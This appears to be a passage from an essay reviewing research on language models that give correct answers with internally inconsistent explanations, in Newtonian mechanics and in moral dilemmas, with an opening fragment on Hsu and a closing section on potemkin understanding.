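For the gluon formula, the physicists knew in advance which checks a correct answer had to pass, and a wrong formula would very probably have failed them. Hsu had a comparable test, because Gisin and Polchinski had already shown that Weinberg's theory permits faster-than-light signals. He applied his condition to that theory, found that it met the condition, and then used the unproven breakdown of microcausality to explain the result away.

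## Mechanics: correct answers with explanations that break the theory

Language models now answer most introductory mechanics questions correctly, but some of their explanations still contradict the theory they rely on. These contradictions are easy to locate because physicists agree on how Newtonian mechanics applies to such questions. A school physics textbook is enough to check an explanation of why a satellite stays in orbit, whereas few people can check a paper on nonlinear quantum mechanics.

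### A satellite in two reference frames

Here is one explanation of a satellite in a circular orbit: "Gravity is balanced by centrifugal force, so the net force is zero, and the satellite accelerates towards the Earth." Each half resembles something in a textbook.

A reference frame is a viewpoint from which someone measures positions and motions. Newton's second law, F = ma, says that the net force F on an object equals its mass m times its acceleration a. In a frame that neither rotates nor accelerates, the only force on the satellite is gravity. The satellite accelerates even at a constant speed v, because its direction keeps changing, and this acceleration is v²/r towards the centre of the circle. The second law then gives

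GMm/r² = mv²/r,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and r the distance from the Earth's centre. For a 1,000 kg satellite 400 km up, the force is about 8,700 newtons and the acceleration 8.7 m/s². Nothing balances gravity in this frame. If something did, the satellite would fly off in a straight line.

The other frame turns with the satellite, about once every 92 minutes. In that frame the satellite is at rest, although gravity still pulls on it. To keep using F = ma, physicists add an outward centrifugal force, which for this satellite is also 8,700 newtons.

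| | Frame that does not turn | Frame that turns with the satellite | The explanation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net force | 8,700 N towards the Earth | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 8.7 m/s² towards the Earth | 0 | Towards the Earth |
| Agrees with F = ma? | Yes | Yes | No |

The explanation combines the net force from the rotating frame with the acceleration from the non-rotating frame, which implies that zero force gives a 1,000 kg satellite an acceleration of 8.7 m/s². This is a blend because the two frames are separate ways of accounting for forces, and the satellite accelerates in only one of them.

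Both halves would be true if the writer had switched frames halfway through, but the words "so" and "and" present them as steps in one argument. The writer could repair the explanation by naming the frames. The forces cancel in the frame that turns with the satellite, where it stays at rest, while in a non-rotating frame gravity alone bends its path into a circle.

A pupil who gave the original explanation would still get full marks on a multiple-choice question about whether the satellite accelerates, so several physics-education researchers who test chatbots also read the explanations.

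### ChatGPT in 2023

In one of the earliest cases, Gregorcic and Pendrill gave a simple mechanics problem to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Polverini and Gregorcic (2023), in *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT*, describe ChatGPT's reasoning as wrong and often contradictory. They add that dos Santos later gave the same problem to ChatGPT-4 and got a correct, detailed answer without any inconsistency.

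In *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4*, West (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Force Concept Inventory, a set of 30 multiple-choice questions about force and motion, and asked for a brief explanation with each answer. GPT-3.5 got 15 questions right, but five of its explanations for those answers included a false statement that the argument did not need. West found almost all the explanations for its 15 wrong answers either random or internally inconsistent. He notes that students' wrong answers, by contrast, often follow logically from a mistaken premise.

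In one question, a ball is swinging in a circle on a string, and the string breaks while the ball is moving north. The ball then continues north in a straight line. GPT-3.5 correctly stated that the ball would move along the tangent to the circle, but then inferred from the ball's northward motion that its velocity along the tangent would point east. The tangent is the direction in which the ball is moving when the string breaks, so this explanation has the same velocity pointing both north and east. GPT-3.5 next claimed that gravity, which pulls downwards, would curve the path to the west, and it chose the option in which the ball sets off north and curves west.

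West suggests this happened because the word "tangential" often appears near descriptions of circular motion, whereas "north" does not. The model could therefore produce the right principle without working out what it meant for this ball.

GPT-4 got 28 questions right, and West judged 26 of its explanations entirely correct. Only one explanation contained the kind of logical failure he had seen in GPT-3.5. On another question, about pushing a box against friction, GPT-4 chose an option that the key marked wrong but that would be right if air resistance mattered. Its explanation was coherent and fitted that choice.

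GPT-4 did worse when West asked about similar physics in everyday language. He described a parent and a toddler pushing toy vehicles off a table, and asked whether the parent's big truck landed further away than the toddler's small car because it was bulkier. GPT-4 replied that if both got roughly the same push, the heavier truck would leave the table with more momentum and so travel further. But under Newton's laws, the same force acting over the same distance, or for the same time, gives the heavier truck a lower speed. Both toys take equally long to fall, so the truck lands closer to the table. GPT-4's assumption of similar pushes therefore contradicts its conclusion, although it had correctly answered the inventory question that inspired this one. West ran only three such informal tests, and he notes that other people got better answers with different wording.

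The text that models learn from contains both Newton's ideas and everyday ones, which Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023) describe as largely incompatible in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*. GPT-4 normally solved the inventory accurately, but when they told it to answer like a student with a particular misconception, its answers resembled real students' in some respects. West had failed to get novice answers by telling GPT-4 to pretend it did not know Newton's laws, perhaps because that prompt did not name a specific wrong idea. GPT-4 could answer from more than one framework depending on the prompt, though this does not show that it mixed them within one answer.

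In October 2023 ChatGPT gained the ability to process images. Polverini and Gregorcic (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, gave ChatGPT-4 screenshots of 26 questions about graphs of motion, 60 times each. In half of the 1,560 responses, they marked the reasoning and the accuracy of the graph description separately. On average ChatGPT scored about as well as students taking a high-school-level course. Its reasoning was mostly correct, but it often misdescribed the graphs. In 8% of responses it gave no usable answer, typically because its own solution matched none of the five options.

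An explanation that reasons correctly from a misread graph is false but can still be coherent.

### A relative-motion test that was not online

The Force Concept Inventory is decades old, and models may have seen its questions and answers in training. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a new 21-question test on relative motion that had not yet been published online. Many questions involve switching reference frames, the step that goes wrong in the satellite explanation.

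Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave each question 30 times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, as a screenshot with a drawing. The prompt told the model to describe the picture, reason step by step and then choose an answer. The researchers checked all 1,890 responses, including those with correct answers, for whether the description was right, whether the physics was right and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. The last check is a limited test of self-consistency.

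Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. The comparison between models is unfair to GPT-5.2, because it ran without extended reasoning and both Gemini models ran with it. The researchers wanted to fix the randomness of GPT-5.2's output, and OpenAI's interface allowed that only with extended reasoning switched off.

In this setting GPT-5.2 missed one question in all 30 runs, although 84% of the students got it right. Alice is travelling along a river by boat while a drone flies straight across to the opposite bank, and the question asks how the drone's speed relative to Alice compares with its speed relative to the ground. If the drone flies at v and the boat moves at u, the speed relative to Alice is

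√(v² + u²),

which is always greater than v. GPT-5.2 answered every time that nobody could tell without knowing the two speeds.

Tufino and colleagues traced all 30 errors to how the model read the picture. It described the drone's path as partly along the river. If the path made an angle θ with the boat's course, the relative speed would be √(v² + u² − 2uv cos θ), which can be greater or smaller than v. The model's answer was therefore right for the scene it described, and the researchers counted its physics as correct and its answer as consistent with that physics.

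On another question GPT-5.2 did the reverse and gave a correct answer with an impossible explanation. The question asks how steeply the water surface tilts in a container sliding down a rough slope. GPT-5.2 chose the right option in only one of the 30 baseline runs. The researchers report that in that run it reasoned that the water surface would be steeper than the slope itself, then misread the drawings and picked the correct one by accident.

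A short calculation shows why that is impossible. Let the slope have angle α and let μ be the coefficient of friction, the ratio of the friction to the force pressing the container against the slope. The container accelerates downhill at

a = g(sin α − μ cos α),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Measured from inside the container, the water behaves as though gravity had lost this much of its downhill part. What remains is μg cos α along the slope and g cos α into it. Still water settles at right angles to the remaining pull, so its surface makes an angle of

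α − arctan μ

with the horizontal. Without friction it is parallel to the slope, and any friction makes it less steep. An explanation in which only gravity and friction act on the container therefore rules out the surface that GPT-5.2 described.

GPT-5.2 contradicted itself more openly about a pendulum in free fall. The pendulum is a weight on a rigid rod, already swinging when the whole apparatus starts to fall. For an observer falling with it, gravity has no effect, and the rod keeps the weight moving in a circle at constant speed. GPT-5.2 gave this answer in 18 of 30 runs. In the other 12, its explanation was that the circular motion could not continue and the weight would therefore move in a straight line, but it selected "parabolic motion" as the closest description. A parabola is curved, and even the straight line contradicts the set-up, because it would take the weight further from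 the pivot than the rigid rod allows.

In two runs of another question, GPT-5.2 described the diagram incorrectly at first, then correctly at the end of its reasoning, and chose the right answer. Someone who marked only the answers would have missed the earlier error.

### What improved

Tufino and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.2 at two levels of extended reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

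| Question | Reasoning off | Medium | High | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in free fall | 60 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Orbital motion | 43 | 97 | 93 | 81 |
| Liquid on a frictionless slope | 7 | 60 | 90 | 21 |
| Liquid on a rough slope | 3 | 23 | 13 | 39 |
| Drone and boat | 0 | 7 | 13 | 84 |
| All 21 questions | 73 | 85 | 86 | 62 |

Reasoning almost eliminated the errors that the researchers attributed to physics, such as those on the pendulum and orbital motion. It helped much less with the drone and the rough slope, where the model misread the drawing. This makes sense because more reasoning from a wrong description tends to lead to the same wrong answer.

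Outright contradictions between reasoning and answer also seem to have become rarer. West found them, or something close to them, in almost all of GPT-3.5's wrong answers. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 had fewer than 20 in 630 responses, most of them about the pendulum. The two studies used different questions and marking, so the comparison is rough. Tufino and colleagues' marking also misses a contradiction inside the reasoning if the final answer follows from part of it. They marked explanations only for the runs with reasoning off, so the table does not show how often the improved answers came with sound explanations.

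These results will date quickly. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, less than four months after its release. For a student using such a model, the average score matters less than whether the model gets the question at hand right. Tufino and colleagues warn that a model's text may seem sound even when the model has misread the picture.

### Many local rules in place of one theory

A model that can state Newton's laws can still write an explanation that breaks them, possibly because it has learned many local rules instead of a single theory that covers every case. Each rule is reliable only for a narrow range of cases. In the satellite example, one rule might connect orbits with acceleration towards the centre, and another might connect staying up with balanced forces. Each rule produces a clause that is reasonable on its own, but the clauses may contradict each other.

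Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for such rules in a model trained only to predict orbits. In the seventeenth century, Kepler showed that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would also go from predicting orbits to learning the law that explains them.

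The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded each as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next position in a sequence. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that a planet had not moved.

Next they fine-tuned the model, training it further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. They gave the model 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

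They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, each with one planet and one star, and tested it on 1,000 others. To make the test easier, they included two true values from each test system in the training data. Finally, they applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the model's predictions.

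| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple prediction method and searched for a formula in the same way. This time the search found Newton's law in all five samples, so the search works when the predictions are good enough.

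Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned "piecemeal heuristics", or rules of thumb. They found something similar with models trained on the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned these models to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The models had apparently learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move, which was all they were originally trained to do.

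The experiment shows that the model's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it doesn't show that the model contained five separate laws. All five formulas describe the predictions of one fine-tuned model. If those predictions follow no simple law, the search will still return some formula, and probably a different one for each sample. Vafa and colleagues say only that the model behaves "as if" it constructs a different law for each sample.

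### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the model had learned some of the physics and that fine-tuning then destroyed it. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained model unchanged and fitted a linear probe to it, a simple formula that estimates a quantity, here the force, from the numbers inside a model. On systems unlike those in training, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, where 1 is a perfect match. After fine-tuning, the model's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05.

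Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This could explain the failure on our solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues fitted those after fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. The formula recovered from the probe also differs slightly from Newton's, with a leftover term added to 1/r². And a probe can find information that the model never uses, as Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out.

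Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it had no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly recover a law that depends on distance.

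They trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding noise so that the models learned to tolerate small errors. What the models learned depended on how many positions they were given. With 100 earlier positions, a linear probe could recover the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less accurately. With only two positions, the probe could recover the force almost perfectly but the ellipse less accurately. Two positions are enough in principle to predict the next one, because Newton's laws determine it from the current position and the one before.

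So a model that hasn't learned Newton's law may still have a single consistent theory, in this case Kepler's. The models given 100 positions also made better long-range predictions than those given two. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour a theory that doesn't include forces, and a model trained this way may fail on questions about forces.

These orbit models don't write explanations, and they weren't trained on textbooks. A language model's training text states Newton's laws many times, so the model doesn't need to work them out from positions. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions in five solar systems, along with ten true force values for each system, and asked it to fill in the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were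 wrong. But the prompt did not say that the values were forces, so the models first had to recognise what they were. The test therefore shows little about how the models would explain gravity if asked.

GPT-5.2's answers about the falling pendulum are more direct evidence, because the model answered the same question with a circle in 18 runs and a straight line in 12. The model could have two competing rules, or a single theory that it sometimes applies wrongly. Extended reasoning removed the error, which is consistent with both explanations.

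## Moral advice that moves between duty and consequences

Incoherent moral advice is harder to recognise than an incoherent explanation of mechanics. Physicists agree on what Newton's laws imply, but philosophers disagree about right and wrong, and many think that duties and consequences both matter. A moral answer can draw on both without contradicting itself.

### An absolute duty with an exception

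In deontology, whether an act is right depends on whether it conforms to moral duties, and in its strict forms no outcome can excuse breaking one. In consequentialist theories, it depends on the act's outcomes. The best-known of these is utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one with the best consequences overall. In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character, such as someone honest and kind, would do.

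*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) describes a case that was put to three language models. A woman with late-stage dementia is in her final days. She wakes terrified every morning and asks where her husband is, because she has forgotten he died five years ago. Her child tells her he is at the grocery store.

Suppose a model defended the child like this: "Lying is always wrong, whatever the consequences. But the truth would only make your mother grieve again, so in this case it is right to tell her that he is at the store."

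The opening sentence forbids every lie, but the rest approves of this one. This is a blend because the absolute rule comes from strict deontology and the exception comes from consequentialism, and the two conflict on what the child wants to know. The word "but" makes the exception sound like a qualification, although a rule that holds whatever the consequences can't have an exception based on them.

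The writer could repair the answer by dropping "always" and "whatever the consequences", so that lying is normally wrong but lying to a dying woman who cannot remember the truth is an exception. The writer could also keep the absolute rule and conclude that the child should not lie, however painful the truth is. Or the writer could report that philosophers disagree. Followers of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher who argued for duties without exceptions, would forbid the lie, and utilitarians would allow it. This answer is also coherent, but it gives the child no advice.

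### The case for mixed reasons

Moral pluralists accept several basic principles and hold that none always overrides the others. The British philosopher W. D. Ross defended a well-known version in 1930. He argued that people have duties, such as keeping promises, not harming others and showing gratitude, and that each is binding unless a weightier one conflicts with it. Someone who misses a promised lunch with a friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital does the right thing, but she owes her friend an apology because her promise still mattered.

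Pluralists can argue that single-principle theories give worse answers. A strict deontologist has to tell the woman every morning that her husband is dead, and a strict utilitarian has to approve of killing an innocent person whenever that saves two others and has no further bad effects. Most people reject both conclusions, and a model that weighs honesty against distress is reasoning much as they do. There is no contradiction in holding that honesty matters but that sparing the woman this grief matters more.

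A writer who holds only one moral theory may still use the language of both duty and consequences. Some deontologists accept that a duty gives way when the consequences of keeping it are terrible enough. Rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would produce the most well-being if people followed them, so they can also speak of duties. Counting words such as "duty" and "benefit" therefore won't show whether an answer contradicts itself.

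A pluralist answer becomes incoherent if it also claims that one of its rules is absolute. Separate answers conflict if they weigh the same considerations in the same case and reach opposite conclusions, with no reason that applies to only one of them. But if the considerations are closely balanced, pluralists can argue that both choices may be permissible. The answers then conflict only if the person ought to do something according to one answer and ought not to do it according to the other.

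A critic could object that pluralism makes consistency too easy. If a model can weigh duties and consequences differently each time, it can justify any pair of verdicts, and readers can't use its explanation of one case to predict its verdict on the next. This is a fair complaint about answers that end with "it depends on the circumstances" and give no explanation of how. Pluralists can answer it by requiring a reason that settles one case to count in any similar case.

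### Reasons given before and after a decision

In the original trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 dilemmas of this type. In each, a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must kill one of two people or groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. The people differed in age, gender, social status and fitness, and each group had one to five members. The researchers collected more than 400,000 answers from dozens of models.

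After reading about 100 answers, they drew up a list of 16 kinds of reason. They classed eight as consequentialist, among them saving the most lives and saving whoever will contribute most to society. The eight they classed as deontological include treating everyone as equals, protecting the vulnerable and choosing at random. A judging model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each answer with one or more of these reasons, the most relevant first. The score is

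score = share of outcome-based reasons − share of duty-based reasons,

which runs from −1 (all duty) to +1 (all outcomes). The top reason counts fully, the next one half, the next a third. An answer that appeals mainly to the number of lives and then to equality would score 2/3 − 1/3, or +0.33, on its own.

Samway and colleagues asked for the reasoning before the decision in some runs and after it in others.

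| Dilemmas about | Score, reasons before decision | Score, reasons after decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Fitness | +0.03 | +0.24 |
| Social status | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| All | +0.05 | +0.23 |

The paper's abstract describes chains of thought as tending to favour deontological principles, and later explanations as shifting towards consequences. The shift appears in every row, but the chains of thought favour duty only relative to the later explanations. A score of +0.05 means that about 53% of the reasons given before a decision were outcome-based, compared with about 62% afterwards. Only the dilemmas about gender and social status drew mostly duty-based reasons beforehand.

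These figures don't show a model deciding for one reason and then giving another, because the reasons given before and after a decision come from separate answers. The decisions also differed between those answers, and different decisions usually need different defences. On a scale where 0 means always saving the smaller group and 1 means always saving the larger, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

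The prompts differed in wording as well as order. When the researchers asked for a decision followed by a "scratchpad", the models usually wrote the scratchpad first, so the researchers renamed it "reasoning" for those runs. The new word may account for some of the shift.

To check the judging model, a graduate student labelled 64 answers by hand, and another student labelled eight of the same answers. The students had marked about 85% of the reasons Gemini found (precision 0.845), and Gemini found about 86% of the reasons they had marked (recall 0.859). The two students agreed closely on the eight answers. This is reasonable agreement on a small sample, but all 64 answers came from runs in which the model reasoned first. The check therefore does not measure how accurately Gemini labelled the later explanations, which make up half of the comparison.

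The labels are also debatable. Models that often appealed to everyone's equal worth, which is labelled a duty-based reason, tended to save the larger group more often. Utilitarians also count every life equally, which is why they save the larger group. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to either theory.

They also found that every model gave more duty-based reasons when the groups were equal in size and more outcome-based reasons when they were unequal. The difference was larger in more capable models. The researchers interpret this as models adapting their ethical framework to the situation, but a pluralist with one unchanging view would do the same. When both groups contain two people, a pluralist would have to decide based on fairness because the same number of lives is at stake in each group.

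In five of six comparisons, a model trained to reason before answering gave more outcome-based reasons than the most similar model without that training, so longer reasoning does not always come with more talk of duty.

Some answers printed in the paper do contradict themselves. One model had to choose whether to save two homeless people or two executives. It wrote that there was no justifiable reason to prefer either group, that choosing by socio-economic status would be "discriminatory and unethical", and that tossing a coin would be best. It had no way to choose at random, so it saved the homeless people. Its reason was that they might not have the resources to recover from an injury, which is a judgment based on the socio-economic status it had ruled out.

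Gemini labelled this answer with four reasons, all duty-based, so it scores −1. A consistent answer that really did choose at random would score the same. In another example, the model had to choose between saving five men and five homeless people. It wrote that it might be slightly better to save the group of higher social standing, then saved the homeless people. That answer also scores −1, because the score measures which kinds of reason a model uses, not whether those reasons are consistent with each other.

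### The same case in three wordings

Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions directly, by comparing answers to different wordings of the same case. Besides the woman with dementia, they used three other cases:

- A library manager has to divide money between busy branches and small ones.
- A hospital director can fund either a palliative wing for 10 terminally ill children or a screening clinic that would save 50 adults a year.
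- A company's rules require a manager to fire an employee who has broken them repeatedly but is sorry.

For each case, they wrote three prompts meant to suggest deontology, three for utilitarianism and three for virtue ethics, without naming any of them. They gave the resulting 36 prompts to three fairly small models that anyone can download: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared answers only within the same model, case and framework, so each set of three answers gave three pairs.

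People and Gemini-based programs translated the 108 answers into modal logic, which has symbols for "necessarily" and "possibly". One branch adds symbols for obligatory (O), permitted (P) and forbidden (F). Two answers contradict each other if one translates to F(lie) and the other to P(lie) in the same circumstances.

In the abstract, the researchers report contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from the dementia case with the deontological prompts, where they counted conflicts in seven of nine pairs (all three of Llama's, two of GPT-OSS's and two of Mistral's). Across the whole study, their tables list 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, about 18%.

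| Framework | Conflicting pairs, out of 36 | Average calculated from the pairs | Average printed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 | 25% | 25% |
| Utilitarianism | 7 | 19% | 22% |
| Virtue ethics | 3 | 8% | 14% |

Two of the three printed averages don't match the rows above them. The errors are small and don't affect the 78%, but the way the researchers identified a conflict has larger problems.

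### What the seven conflicts contain

The paper's first worked example concerns two of Llama's answers. In one, Llama wrote that the moral correctness of the lie "depends on the motivations and consequences". In the other, it wrote that this depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother and on considering the long-term consequences. Nokhiz and colleagues translated the answers as

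M ↔ B and M ↔ O(W ∧ E),

where ↔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". M stands for the choice being morally correct, B for motivations and consequences forming the basis of the decision, W for weighing honesty against harm, and E for considering the long term. Together the formulas imply

B ↔ O(W ∧ E).

The researchers object that this equates a fact about the decision with an obligation. Equating the two is odd but not contradictory, since all three formulas are true if the lie is right, the decision rests on motivations and consequences, and the child ought to do the weighing.

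The oddity comes from translating "depends on" as "if and only if", which is not what it means. Whether a picnic goes ahead can depend on the weather and also on who is free, without contradiction. All three of Llama's conflicts in this case rest on this translation.

GPT-OSS's two conflicts are more substantial. It wrote in one answer that a strict Kantian ethic would condemn any lie, and in another that a strict deontological rule requires the truth. In a third, it described Kantian deontology as prizing "absolute honesty" but then let the duty to preserve dignity "override" truth-telling. This third account of Kant's theory conflicts with the first two and is also incoherent on its own, since nothing can override an absolute duty. GPT-OSS's advice hardly changed, though, as it recommended in all three answers comforting the mother over insisting on the truth.

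One of Mistral's conflicts is only a difference in firmness. Mistral wrote in one answer that respecting the mother's right to the truth "is essential", and in another that telling the truth "may be seen as an ethical duty". In the remaining conflict, it called the "universal duty to always tell the truth" a fundamental ethical principle in one answer, but made the morality of the lie depend on individual values and beliefs in another. These two answers contradict each other because a duty that always binds everyone cannot depend on each person's values.

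Mistral also contradicted itself within a single answer, which called the duty universal but ended by recommending a balancing act that "depends on individual circumstances and values". This closely resembles the invented defence of the child. The words "universal duty to always tell the truth" came from the prompt, so Mistral seems to have accepted the user's absolute rule and then added its usual advice about balance.

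On this reading, three of the seven conflicts involve a real contradiction and four do not.

The worked examples for the other frameworks have similar weaknesses. In the library case, Llama called funding the branches evenly "morally justifiable" and "morally correct", and the translation made it obligatory. Only the claim that it is obligatory conflicts with Llama's later remark that favouring the busy branches could also be justified. In the employee case, Llama wrote that firing might be the only correct option for a company that values strict rules, and elsewhere that the manager should explore alternatives before a final decision. These statements are compatible, because a manager can explore the alternatives and then fire the employee.

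### When a change of wording changes the case

Nokhiz and colleagues say their three wordings differ only in surface phrasing, but some of them ask about different acts. In the dementia case, one deontological prompt says that the lie violates the universal duty to tell the truth, and then asks, "Is this morally correct?", where "this" refers to the lie. The other two criticise telling the truth as rigid or harmful and end with the same question, so "this" refers to telling the truth.

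The utilitarian prompts also change the facts. In one, the truth causes suffering "without any long-term benefit". In another, the mother might discover the truth by accident, and her distress could then severely outweigh the comfort. A utilitarian ought to respond to that difference. GPT-OSS did, calling the lie context-dependent in response to the first prompt and unjustified in response to the second.

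Llama's answers about the hospital are better evidence of incoherence, because the deontological prompts all gave the same facts. When the prompt included the objection that the clinic would treat the children's suffering as mere statistics, Llama criticised the palliative wing for disregarding the value of human life. When the prompt included the argument that the director should save the 50 adults because every life has equal worth, Llama criticised the clinic for reducing life to statistics and praised the wing for respecting the children's dignity. Pluralism does not justify this reversal, because Llama gave no reason for weighing the same lives differently.

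Sycophancy does not explain it either, because both times Llama's response opposed the option the prompt favoured. Llama's criticism of the director who chose the palliative wing also included thephrase "a utilitarian calculus that sacrifices the greater good", although the greater good is what a utilitarian calculus is supposed to maximise.

The translation into logic missed a similar reversal. When a prompt called equal funding for the libraries fair, Llama replied that giving priority to busy branches was more defensible. When another prompt called expanding only the busy branches discriminatory, Llama agreed and recommended equal funding. The table for deontology shows no conflict, perhaps because the translation turned "more defensible" and "justifiable" into separate symbols that can both apply. The method therefore counts some harmless differences as contradictions and misses at least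 one clear change of advice.

Even the clear reversals may not be due to the wording. The study reports one answer per prompt, and a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Testing this would require repeating each wording many times and checking whether the answers differ more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

Researchers can also change which framework a model uses without altering the prompt. In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) edited the internal processing of three older models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. They looked for layers where the same components feed into some units associated with utilitarianism and others associated with deontology, then weakened the signal to the units for the framework they did not want. They report that this alone made the models argue more often from the framework they wanted. One of their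 measures counts an answer as utilitarian if it names only utilitarianism, so an answer with that label could still contain reasons of both kinds.

### The lever and the footbridge

Nokhiz and colleagues studied small models. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) questioned some of that year's leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, about two versions of the trolley problem. In one, pulling a lever diverts the trolley from five people towards one. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

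Seven of the eight models would pull the lever, but six of those seven would not push. Gemini would do both, saying the numbers are the same. Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case.

GPT-5's answers supported pulling the lever to minimise total harm, but opposed pushing the person because that would be direct, intentional killing. If minimising harm were the only principle, pushing would also be required. The two answers are compatible if a second principle limits how one may prevent harm. The difference between diverting a threat and using a person to block it, a distinction many people make, gives a reason for treating the cases differently. Neuman and colleagues call the overall pattern "constrained pluralism", meaning that the models' answers draw on several kinds of reason, but preventing harm and being fair usually limit the rest.

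This is a reasonable description of the models' choices, but the study is weaker evidence about their explanations. The paper mostly summarises each reason in a few words, so a reader can't tell whether any model called a principle absolute when explaining its choice. The models also identified the famous dilemmas and had learned the usual arguments, and may have repeated a pattern common in human writing. Neuman and colleagues suggest repeating the prompts in fresh conversations and changing one morally relevant detail at a time.

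The eight models described their own moral reasoning as based mainly on social contracts and universal principles, but seven of them then ended up choosing betrayal in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A model could defend its choice by treating the game as a problem about payoffs, not morality. It would have contradicted itself only if it had claimed to follow its universal principles in every choice.

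## Correct definitions followed by contradictory use

There is usually less room to argue about whether a model has contradicted its own definition than about whether a moral verdict breaks the principle behind it. If a model writes that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, then offers a poem with eight syllables in the middle line, anyone can see the conflict by counting.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. They call this kind of failure a "potemkin", after Potemkin villages, which were elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

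### Exams written for people

A teacher can't ask a student about every possible haiku, so she asks a few questions and infers the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, a student who believes that the middle line has eight syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku.

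The researchers describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f. It assigns 1 to every text that the interpretation counts as valid, whether a definition or an example, and 0 to every other text. The correct interpretation is f\*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that, if a person's interpretation satisfies

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S,

then f = f\* everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if it meets this condition on S but its interpretation differs from f\* elsewhere.

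Passing an exam built from keystones therefore shows that a model understands a concept only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. But a model might reproduce the textbook definition of a haiku and still miscount syllables in ways no student would. Its exam score would then predict how it does on similar questions, but not whether it can write a haiku.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tried stricter keystones, which required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition. The share of concepts on which models then answered all ten further questions correctly rose from 19% to 40%. This is a demanding standard, since a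 model that got each question right 91% of the time would meet it only about 39% of the time. The LessWrong objection weakens the comparison with people, but a model's correct definition can still be a poor guide to how well it uses the concept.

### Failures after a correct definition

The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 11 psychological biases and 9 concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task.

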